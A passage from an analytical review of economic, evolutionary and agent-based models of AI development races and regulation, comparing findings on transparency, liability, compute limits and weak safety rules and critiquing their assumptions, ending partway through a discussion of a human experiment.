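The number m measures the decisiveness of the race, or how likely a small lead is to bring victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and practically always at m = 100. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to Armstrong's.

Making a race more decisive usually makes it more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting precautions. Decisiveness also changes whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, two states with similar capabilities cut their precautions sharply, while two that are far apart take fewer risks. When capabilities are private, a weak state can't tell whether it is far behind, so it takes risks to keep up.

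In a race of low decisiveness, even a state with a close rival gains little by cutting corners, so the first effect weakens and public information is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that secrecy is more dangerous when m is below 6 and openness is more dangerous when it is above 6, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. The claim that openness about capabilities is more dangerous therefore holds only in highly decisive races, and even there the difference can be tiny. At the same values of µ and enmity, Armstrong's formulas, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a risk of about 49 percent under both secrecy and openness.

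Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify. They suggest that people who expect fast and certain progress probably believe the race is decisive, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. After the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's earlier fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

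They also match one historical race to each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. Their example of private information and a large gap is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This example fits the model, but one hand-picked race for each combination only illustrates the model. Testing it would require a list of races chosen without knowing how they turned out.

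One extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues matters more for AI than the historical cases do. In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas in reality several companies release powerful systems. When the loser's precautions count too, safety falls further, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the table's case with a 50 percent risk, µ and enmity are both 1 and no state knows any state's capability, including its own. If the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally, that risk rises to 75 percent.

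### More companies and more computing power

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong's teams have no budgets. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Resources devoted to speed raise a firm's chance of building AGI first, and resources devoted to safety lower the chance that AGI turns out to be catastrophic.

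If more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This agrees with most of Armstrong's results on the number of teams.

The effect of giving each firm more resources depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

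More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance that AGI is catastrophic depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm has room to work on both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are more.

A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI whether there are few firms or many, but with few firms it could also make AGI more dangerous when it came. A regulator would need to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. This requires counting the firms and estimating whether achieving AGI is worth the risk to a firm, and that estimate depends on a probability of catastrophe that nobody can measure.

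The result depends on each firm doing safety work out of its own budget. If universities or government institutes did much of that work, they could continue it while the companies slowed down, and the delay would be more valuable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious, publicly backed project can improve matters in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, this is partly because private competitors respond by being more careful.

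### When companies can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once, whereas the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep reacting to each other. Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for when both companies stay exactly level with the model's rising safety threshold.

Whether the companies race or pace depends on four numbers. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The safety threshold rises at a speed g, where 1 is the companies' top speed. The last number, λ, is the risk of disaster that comes with racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a constant rate. Starting from a tie at the safety threshold, they prove the following:

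| Risk from racing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies get when both race instead of both pacing. Below it, both companies do better when both race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public may still lose, because the companies count their own lost profits but not the harm to everyone else. Between the cutoffs, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with λ at 0.9, if the rival always races, a company that is slightly ahead gets a value of 0.3448 by racing on and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Above the upper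 cutoff, the danger is so great that a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same example, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make pacing possible. Pacing also depends on how early the companies start. If capability is already far beyond the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that supports pacing in other cases, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

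Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide new capabilities until they release a product. A company that breaks an agreement to pace can now build a lead before its rival finds out. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay before discovery is short enough. For a danger that is constant above the safety threshold, and with α, β and g as before, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.09 units of the model's time at λ = 0.6 and about 0.61 at λ = 0.9. Increasing the danger by 50% therefore lets the agreement survive a delay almost seven times as long. This is a serious practical problem because estimates of the danger differ by far more than 50%.

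The paper suggests that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. This supports the first part of Amodei's proposal, but only between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness makes pacing an equilibrium, and above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium however long the delay is.

### A disaster that cancels out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back if the danger is great enough. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the danger makes no difference. In Tan's model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so.

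Suppose that AGI is worth 30 to whoever deploys it safely and nothing to the loser, that deploying costs 10, and that the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A disaster costs each player 200. A player who deploys can expect

0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −26

and a player who waits while the rival deploys can expect

−0.2 × 200 = −40

Deploying has a negative expected value, but waiting is worse. The expected loss from a disaster, 40, appears in both lines and cancels out. If the disaster caused a loss of 400, the expected values would be −66 for deploying and −80 for waiting, still 14 apart. A player in this example deploys whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, however large the loss from a disaster.

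The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will certainly deploy, and with a system that is no safer. If the rival might also wait, and nobody gains or loses anything when both do, then waiting is the better choice in the example once the chance that the rival waits exceeds 35 percent. If the disaster causes a loss of 400, that threshold falls to 17.5 percent, so the size of the disaster matters again, and a bigger one makes restraint easier.

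Tan discusses an earlier game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the results differ because the earlier game models the choice before a race starts, whereas the new model assumes that the race is under way and the rival is accelerating. This describes the two models fairly, but companies can still watch each other and slow down after a race has started, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the race being under way isn't enough to justify taking the rival's acceleration as given.

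The cancellation also fails if the players disagree about whose system is safer. A player who believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent expects going first to cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. With a loss of 200 from a disaster, that is a benefit of 20. This exceeds the cost of deploying, so in the example the player would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. A worse disaster would increase the benefit of going first and make the race more intense. Tan suggests that the heads of several AI companies reason this way.

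Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. This follows if the warning shot changes only how bad people think a disaster could be, but it might also change how likely they think one is. If the players came to believe that AGI had a 40 percent chance of being safe instead of 80 percent, the value at which they deploy would double from 12.5 to 25. If a warning shot also made governments more willing to stop a reckless developer, each player would have more reason to expect its rival to be held back. Tan's model is therefore weak evidence that a warning shot would fail to slow the race, though it does give good reason not to count on one.

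One remedy Tan proposes is liability that falls only on the player who deploys, since a loss that the other player doesn't share can't cancel out. If the liability is twice each player's loss from the disaster, the first player waits until AGI is worth the risk to both. In the example, that liability is 400, and it raises the deployment value from 12.5 to 112.5. Tan concedes that nobody could set aside twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability still helps, and one of 50 would raise the deployment value to 25.

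Tan's formula does not match the proposed policy. In the formula, the player pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas under the proposal a company puts down a deposit and loses it if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. Such a deposit gives companies a reason to get a certificate, but how much this improves safety depends on how well the certification tests detect unsafe systems.

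Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. The loser would have to receive about 44 percent of AGI's value for this to have the same effect as the liability of 400.

### Rules that are too weak

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a safety rule can do damage even if companies already meet it. In their analysis, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Each can invest in performance and in safety, and they share the revenue.

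In the simplest example, the developer brings safety up to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.45, which it already does. The developer knows the specialist must now reach 0.45 anyway, so it stops investing in safety to save money. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, so the rule lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.45.

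With the payoffs in this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so nothing changes. A minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for specialists will backfire whenever each company would have invested in both safety and performance without it. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment. They found no backfiring when the rule applied only to the developer. Suitable minimums for both companies can raise profits for both, because each can then rely on the other to do its share.

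This paper models a supply chain, not a race, and leaves competition between developers to future work. It is still relevant to race policy because a government that does not want to slow its leading developers may be tempted to regulate only the companies that use their AI models.

### Where the answers agree and where they reverse

| Policy question | Model | Answer | What the answer turns on |
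|---|---|---|---|
| More transparency | Armstrong and colleagues | More dangerous than if nobody knows anything; otherwise it depends on enmity | Teams choose once, and the highest score always wins |
| More transparency | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safer than secrecy, except in highly decisive races | How surely a small lead brings victory |
| More transparency | Fudenberg and Koh | Makes pacing easier | A company can respond when its rival speeds up |
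| More transparency | Tan | Calms the race early, then sets off a sprint | The winner takes everything |
| Fewer firms | Armstrong and colleagues | Usually safer | What teams know, and how much capability matters |
| Fewer firms | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safer | The firms share a fixed pool of resources |
| Limits on computing power | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Later AGI, but more dangerous if there are few firms | Safety work comes out of the firms' own resources |
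| Limits on computing power | Fudenberg and Koh, with a lower top speed | Makes pacing easier | Safety research doesn't slow down too |
| Weak rules | Laufer and colleagues | Can reduce safety | A developer can leave safety work to the specialist |
| Weak rules | Armstrong and colleagues, if nobody knows any capability | No effect | Each team does all its own safety work |
| Liability | Tan | More caution | Only the player who deploys pays |
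| Liability | Fudenberg and Koh | More caution | Companies count harm beyond their own lost profits |

The most robust conclusion is that competition can lead developers to take fewer precautions than would be best for all of them. All the race models produce this result for at least some input values. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which compares several of these models, calls underinvestment in safety through competition a familiar mechanism.

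This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended Armstrong's model, and many of the others draw on the same economic theory of patent races from around 1980. The modellers also assume that precautions slow a developer down or use resources it could spend on speed. If safety work sometimes helps a company build better products faster, the conclusion is less secure. Laufer and colleagues' supply-chain model allows for that possibility, and weak rules for specialists can still backfire in it.

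The case for fewer firms is fairly robust. The exception in Armstrong's model occurs only when teams know just their own capability and capabilities vary widely, and the risk is already low in those cases. A regulator would still have to weigh the reduction in risk against the usual harms of monopoly.

Liability also makes developers more careful in both models that address it, but its design matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps if the companies take any more of the harm to society into account, even if both do so equally. In Tan's model, a loss that both players share cancels out, so liability has to fall on whoever deploys.

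Most of the models also support the intuition that people take more care when a disaster would be worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for their model. It also holds in Armstrong's model, because a worse disaster makes losing to a rival matter less by comparison, which is equivalent to lowering enmity. Tan's model is an exception, but only when the rival is certain to deploy.

Reducing rivalry, by contrast, does not reliably make the race safer. It does in Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, and sharing the prize does in Tan's. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rise in β, the harm that a rival's progress does to a company's profits, lowers the first cutoff. Companies that hurt each other more gain less by racing together, so they have more reason to pace together if each can quickly see what the other is doing.

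The models reach opposite conclusions about transparency, partly because the word covers two kinds of information. Armstrong and Emery-Xu study what happens when competitors learn how strong they are, while Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when a company can see that its rival has broken an agreement. An evaluator could in principle report that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how capable its models are. But the two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, since a report that a company has gone too fast also reveals something about its position. Tan adds that the effect of monitoring can change near the end of a race. A player has time to be careful while monitoring shows that its rival is years away from AGI, but if it shows that the rival is about to succeed, a player who is behind may rush out an unsafe system.

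Limits on computing power have no consistent effect either. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a limit, but their equations can be used to work out the effect of lowering the companies' top speed. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, cutting the top speed by a quarter halves both cutoffs if safety research continues at its old pace. If safety researchers need the same computers, g falls as well and much of the benefit disappears. A limit that mainly held back the strongest developers would also narrow the spread of capability, which raises the risk in all three versions of Armstrong's model. Companies' records of how they divide computing power between safety and other work would help a regulator settle the question more than choosing the most elegant model would, as would evidence on how much of the safety research companies adopt comes from outside.

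## Evolutionary and agent-based simulations of AI races and regulation

In 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University and three colleagues published the basic evolutionary model of AI races, in which companies copy whoever is doing well. They and others have since extended it many times. They concluded that regulation helps in some races and does harm in others.

### The rules of the game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race towards supremacy in some field of AI. In each round of development, a company either takes safety precautions, which cost c and hold it to speed 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed s. At s = 1.5, a company that always skips them finishes in two thirds of the time. The companies also share an income b each round from the products they already have. The first to finish wins a large prize B, and companies that finish together split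 it.

With probability p, an unsafe company suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned, while its rival is unharmed. In each round, someone may also discover what the company is doing, in which case it loses that round's income. Han and colleagues treat this risk of detection as a simple form of regulation.

Each player follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe player takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

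The population has 100 players, who race in pairs. A player then compares its average payoff with another player's and copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payoff))

where β sets how strongly players respond to success. At β = 0.1, a player copies someone who earns 10 more than it does 73 percent of the time. Very occasionally a player tries a different strategy at random. The modellers then calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates the population.

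### Two thresholds for a short race

In a short race the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Han and colleagues measure payoffs as an average per round. If V is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe company needs, a company's payoffs are roughly these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | V/2 | 0 |
| **Company is unsafe** | (1 − p)sV | (1 − p)sV/2 |

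Two unsafe companies split the prize just as two safe ones do. But they finish s times sooner, which multiplies their average per round by s, and each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. All companies are therefore better off safe when V/2 is greater than (1 − p)sV/2, which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safe play spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, it has the advantage if safe players earn more than unsafe ones when half the population follows each strategy. The modeller adds up each row of the table and compares the totals: V/2 must be greater than (1 − p)s × 3V/2, so

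p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5 the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also gives the higher average payoff, so Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and advise against regulation. Above 0.78, safe development spreads by itself. Between the two thresholds, companies end up developing unsafely although all would earn more if they all developed safely, so the model supports regulation there.

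The conditional strategy doesn't change these thresholds, because a company that starts cutting corners in the second round has already fallen behind. The chance of being found out doesn't change them either, because a company that is caught loses some income but not the prize. That chance is the only regulation in the basic model, so regulation has almost no effect in short races, where it is most needed. To change this, a regulator would have to slow unsafe companies down or take away part of the prize.

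### How the advice changes with s

Suppose that p is 0.5, so an unsafe company has an even chance of ruin.

| Speed gain s | All are better off safe if p is above | Safe play spreads if p is above | Advice at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.72 | Regulate |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | Regulate |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.87 | Don't regulate |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | Don't regulate |

The advice reverses at s = 2. A rule that made every company safe would raise the average payoff by a third at s = 1.5 but cut it by a third at s = 3. Nobody has measured s or p for a real AI developer, so a regulator can't tell which row applies.

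Estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe would also be the wrong values for p, which is the chance that one reckless company ruins itself. With the 15 percent that Roussel and colleagues use for a catastrophe, the model's results would count against regulation as soon as skipping precautions made a company 18 percent faster. The model's average payoff covers only the companies in the race, so it would leave out harm to everyone else.

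### Changing the structure

Averaging payoffs per round strongly affects the results. It implies that a company that finishes early can immediately enter another race with an equally large prize. This may be reasonable for a firm that develops one AI product after another, but not for a single race to advanced AI. If the modeller counts the total payoff from one race instead, s drops out of both thresholds. All companies are then better off safe at any p above 0, and the innovation zone disappears. Getting a useful technology sooner has some value, but the published model makes a prize worth three times as much if it arrives in a third of the time.

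Another assumption is that a safe company gets nothing when its unsafe rival ruins itself, although in a real market it would probably take over many of the rival's customers. If the safe company inherited the whole prize, safe play would spread at a much lower p.

The next table shows how such changes move the thresholds at s = 1.5. Han and colleagues calculated the case with five companies in each race. The other results come from altering their formulas.

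| Version of the model | All are better off safe if p is above | Safe play spreads if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Five companies in each race | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Five players in the population, racing in pairs | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Total payoff from one race | 0 | 0.67 |
| Safe company inherits the prize | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Each unsafe company adds its own risk, and any disaster ruins both | 0.18 | 0.71 |

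Han and colleagues use p = 0.6 to illustrate the need for regulation. If the safe company inherits the prize, safe play spreads at that value and the case for regulation disappears. At p = 0.2, the published model's results weigh against regulation, but counting the total payoff from one race would reverse that conclusion. Both reversals occur with s and p unchanged.

### The advice to encourage risk-taking

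In a long race, the prize is so far off that companies care mainly about their income in each round. Han and colleagues found that companies can then be too cautious, in which case a government should encourage risk-taking.

In their main example, b is 4 and c is 1, so precautions cost a safe company half of its share of the income. If an unsafe company has a 50 percent chance of being found out in each round, safe play spreads whatever the value of p. But when p is below 0.33, the companies would earn more on average if they all took risks, and less monitoring would raise their average payoff.

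This result depends heavily on the cost of precautions. If they cost a tenth of a company's share of the income instead of half, all companies are better off taking them at any p, and there is no reason to encourage risk-taking. As in the short race, the model leaves out harm to the public.

Part of the long-race result also seems to rest on an inconsistency. Han and colleagues state that the risk of disaster grows with the share of rounds in which a company skips precautions. A conditionally safe player facing an unsafe rival skips them in every round but the first, yet its payoff formula includes no chance of disaster. With no monitoring, this formula implies that conditionally safe players can displace unsafe ones when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, although all would earn more by taking risks. If conditionally safe players also bear the risk, that range shrinks to the single point 0.5. The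 result for a 50 percent chance of being found out still holds after this correction, because players who are always safe also spread in that case.

### What copying could represent

*AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article that members of the group wrote for the public in The Conversation, compares the simulated players to technology companies. But the few companies that lead in AI can't watch dozens of races finish before choosing a strategy. The model better fits a market such as medical software, if many small firms develop it and their managers copy the habits of successful competitors. Han and colleagues do write about supremacy in one field at a time, and they acknowledge that general AI may require the results of several races.

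Reducing the population to five players changes the numbers only moderately, as the table shows. With two players, however, safe play never has the advantage, because a safe company can only compare itself with the unsafe rival that beat it.

It makes more difference to policy if companies calculate their best choice instead of copying. In the short race at s = 1.5, a company facing a safe rival does best by staying safe if p is above 0.67, while a company facing an unsafe rival always does best by being unsafe. Above 0.67 there are therefore two equilibria, one with both companies safe and one with both unsafe, and each company needs to trust the other to be safe. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the copying model implies that regulation is needed, although a promise that both calculating companies believe could be enough. Above 0.78, the copying model implies that no regulation is needed, but if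 two calculating companies are already unsafe, neither has a reason to become safe unless the other does.

### Robustness checks and missing data

Han and colleagues varied the speed gain, the risks, the length of the race and the strength of copying. They also changed the model's structure by trying larger races, longer penalties, harm that spreads to rivals and a population without conditional players. Few of the theoretical papers on AI races contain as many structural checks. But Han and colleagues kept the population at 100 and always used copying and average payoffs per round.

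The supplement to *To regulate or not* reports that spreading the harm to safe rivals makes little difference in a short race. This is less reassuring than it looks. A safe company with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose, so the result is almost inevitable. The supplement also assumes that two unsafe companies are no more likely to cause a disaster than one. If each adds its own risk, all companies are better off safe once p passes 0.18 instead of 0.33.

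Han and colleagues did not calibrate any of the parameters, explaining that data on the AI race was not easy to access and that a technology's effects are hard to predict before people use it widely. These difficulties are a good reason to build a model. The central advice is to find out how long the race is and how large the risks are before regulating, which is suitably conditional. The same difficulties are a weaker reason to call the model "directly useful for policy makers", since using it requires the missing numbers. Researchers have since had people play a version of the game, which can test the assumption about copying but can't provide a real company's s or p.

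### Sanctions, pledges and networks

Later papers tested particular policies. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises the finding that sanctioning every unsafe company reduces unsafe play between the two thresholds, where that is desirable, but also suppresses beneficial risk-taking in the innovation zone. In a 2021 paper, the group found that rewards for safe companies can speed up development without this drawback.

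*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a scheme that lets companies choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and punishes only signatories that break it. In the model, this approach gives good results throughout the short race because companies with good reason to take risks can stay out. It still needs someone who can detect when a company breaks the agreement.

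These papers use the same basic payoffs as the original model, so they share its innovation zone. If that zone exists only because the model averages payoffs per round, the advantage of pledges over general sanctions largely disappears, at least in a single race. Agreement among the papers therefore adds little evidence that over-regulation is a real danger.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) changes a more basic assumption of the original model, that any player can meet any other. Here players compete with and copy only those they are linked to in a network. When a few players have far more links than the rest, private and collective interests conflict less, and a regulator who can reach a few well-connected leading companies may be able to influence the whole population. But this result comes from a large network with many followers, and a market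 with five leading companies and few followers may behave differently.

### Users and regulators as players

*Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) adds users, who decide whether to trust an AI system, and regulators, who decide whether to enforce the rules. A regulator may prefer not to enforce them if enforcement costs more than it brings in. The main finding is that safe development and effective regulation depend on users who trust developers only when the regulator has a good record. The regulator is realistic, but by the paper's own account the model does not fully capture the race between AI companies.

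*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can also monitor regulators. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) gives the roles of user, developer and regulator to language models. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose among five strategies, which determine when they adopt the system and how often they check its output. The model represents regulation only as the strength of the punishment for unsafe behaviour. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) applies a similar three-party game to companies that can generate true or false information.

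Copying is even harder to interpret for regulators than for companies. A country usually has one or a few bodies that oversee AI, and they answer to legislatures and courts. They might learn from regulators abroad, but *Trust AI Regulation?* leaves competition between regulatory blocs to future work.

In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues list further gaps. Several AI products may coexist, as open and commercial models already do. Companies may cooperate on safety tests or share large profits, and a public scandal could change their incentives. The basic model gives the slower company no share of the prize. If that company received a quarter, the upper threshold at s = 1.5 would fall from 0.78 to 0.60, and regulation would be necessary over a much smaller range.

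### Simulations with detailed rules

Agent-based models can include institutions that these games leave out. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) simulates AI companies, a government and 2,000 users who choose a model by its quality, price, safety and popularity. It compares five policies, from no intervention to a combination of subsidies, taxes and limits on market share, and runs each 100 times. Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance on the ranking of policies, which the paper calls reliable, but the ranking also depends on how the modellers weighted profits, innovation and harm in their measure of welfare.

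*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) studies a problem that could arise under any law with a sharp threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The simulation is not specific to AI. In it, 80 firms choose among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn by trial and error which strategy pays best after compliance costs, expected penalties and damage to their reputation, and they sometimes copy profitable competitors. Consumers respond to price, quality and perceived risk. The regulator audits firms and, in some versions, changes the rules.

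He compared vague rules with precise ones that a computer can check. Precise rules raised the share of firms operating just inside the legal limit from 37 to 41 percent and the index of consumer harm from 0.175 to 0.202. The best remedy combined random variation in audits with a review whenever harm seemed high, which lowered harm to 0.177 without more audits. Most of this reduction came from the reviews, since harm was 0.179 with reviews alone and 0.197 with random variation alone. Increasing audits by a third without either measure left harm at 0.196.

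The vague rules therefore did about as well on harm as the best precise ones, although He compares the remedies mainly with precise rules that never change. He also chose the cost and harm of each strategy instead of estimating them from a real industry. In the model, making the rules more precise also changes other things, including how fast firms copy each other and how much harm loopholes do, so some of the extra harm was built into the assumptions. He reports very small p-values for the main differences, but points out that they measure random variation between simulation runs, not uncertainty about real firms. Such p-values also shrink as the number of runs increases.

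*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models the AI industry more closely, with six developers instead of 80 firms or 100 players. Each month the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product development. An evaluator publishes test scores, 51 groups of customers choose a developer, and four types of funder decide where to invest. The regulator sees only public scores, news and reports of incidents, and can respond with increasingly severe measures. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator.

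Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study whether evaluators should keep their tests secret so that developers can't tailor their models to the questions. In the runs with language models, secrecy brought scores closer to what customers experienced on 10 of 13 tests but moved them further away on the other three. The secret versions weighted skills slightly differently. For example, a secret test of clinical reasoning gave more weight to general reasoning, in which developers had invested heavily, and less to medical knowledge. Scores rose although the models were no more useful to clinicians. This problem never appeared for clinical reasoning in the rule-based runs that started with a different set of tests.

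The study is a better example of method than of policy advice. Dave and colleagues label each assumption as calibrated, loosely anchored in evidence or stipulated, and the weights behind every score are stipulated. They also checked whether a simple formula could replace the simulation. The formula predicted the direction of change correctly on all 13 tests when they used the developers' skills at the end of a run, but it got three wrong when they used the skills at the start, so the simulation did add something. They have not yet simulated disclosure laws or safety audits, which they list as policies the model could be used to study.

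*GPS-Bench* (2026) notes that modellers rarely score policy simulations against what happened. It proposes reconstructing the people and organisations in a real policy dispute from dated records, hiding part of the outcome and having a simulator predict it. He suggests a narrower test of whether firms cluster near a legal threshold after a regulator makes its rules machine-readable. An AI regulator could similarly check whether developers start keeping their training runs just below a computing threshold, without waiting for the race to end.

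## Experiments with people and language models playing an AI race

Evolutionary models assume that competitors copy whoever is doing well. Researchers can pay ordinary people to play the same kind of game to check this, though they can't run the experiment on real AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Han also co-wrote the original evolutionary model.

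### The rules of the experiment

Each player ran a company that was racing one other player's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved a company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount, in units worth two pence:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
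|---|---|---|
| **Player is safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player is unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onward, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds the player had played unsafely. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

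Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 units each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. In the two riskier groups, both players do better if both stay safe. But each is strongly tempted to play a single unsafe round, because that is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race in the 60 percent group, doing so carries a risk of less than 7 percent.

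### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting data. One was that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But from the second round on, both groups chose unsafe development at nearly the same rate, 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. This is the experiment's firmest result, and the data probably rule out a difference of more than about ten percentage points.

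This result also counts against the copying model. If players are either always safe or always unsafe, the original model's copying rule favours safe play in this game once the maximum risk passes about 66 percent. The two groups faced maximum risks on opposite sides of that threshold but behaved alike.

The other hypothesis was that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices in the race. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play. A single choice is a crude measure of attitude to risk, so this is only modest evidence that it doesn't matter.

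The remaining findings came from exploring the data afterwards, when researchers can try many comparisons and some will look impressive by chance. The best supported is that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In the main analysis, players whose own last move was safe had about 80 percent higher odds of playing unsafely next if their rival had just played unsafely. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

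The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis includes each player's first move and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. The published coefficients also add up to the opposite pattern for players who had just been unsafe, with those who were ahead more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han write of a "fear of falling behind", but they did not measure fear.

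The paper concludes that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but every pair in the experiment competed under the same rules, so there was no comparison group under less pressure.

The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent joined the experiment later, between November 2024 and July 2025. Its players were unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups could easily be chance once the analysis accounts for the players' backgrounds and for how paired players react to each other. A simple comparison finds a significant difference, but it treats paired players as independent. The players' backgrounds differed between groups, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

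### Fitting a model after the results are in

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a new evolutionary model of the game with four strategies. Three are those of the original model: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. The fourth opens unsafely and then copies the rival's last move, and the researchers added it after seeing how people had played. *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the model's predictions at its standard settings, which differ greatly from what people did:

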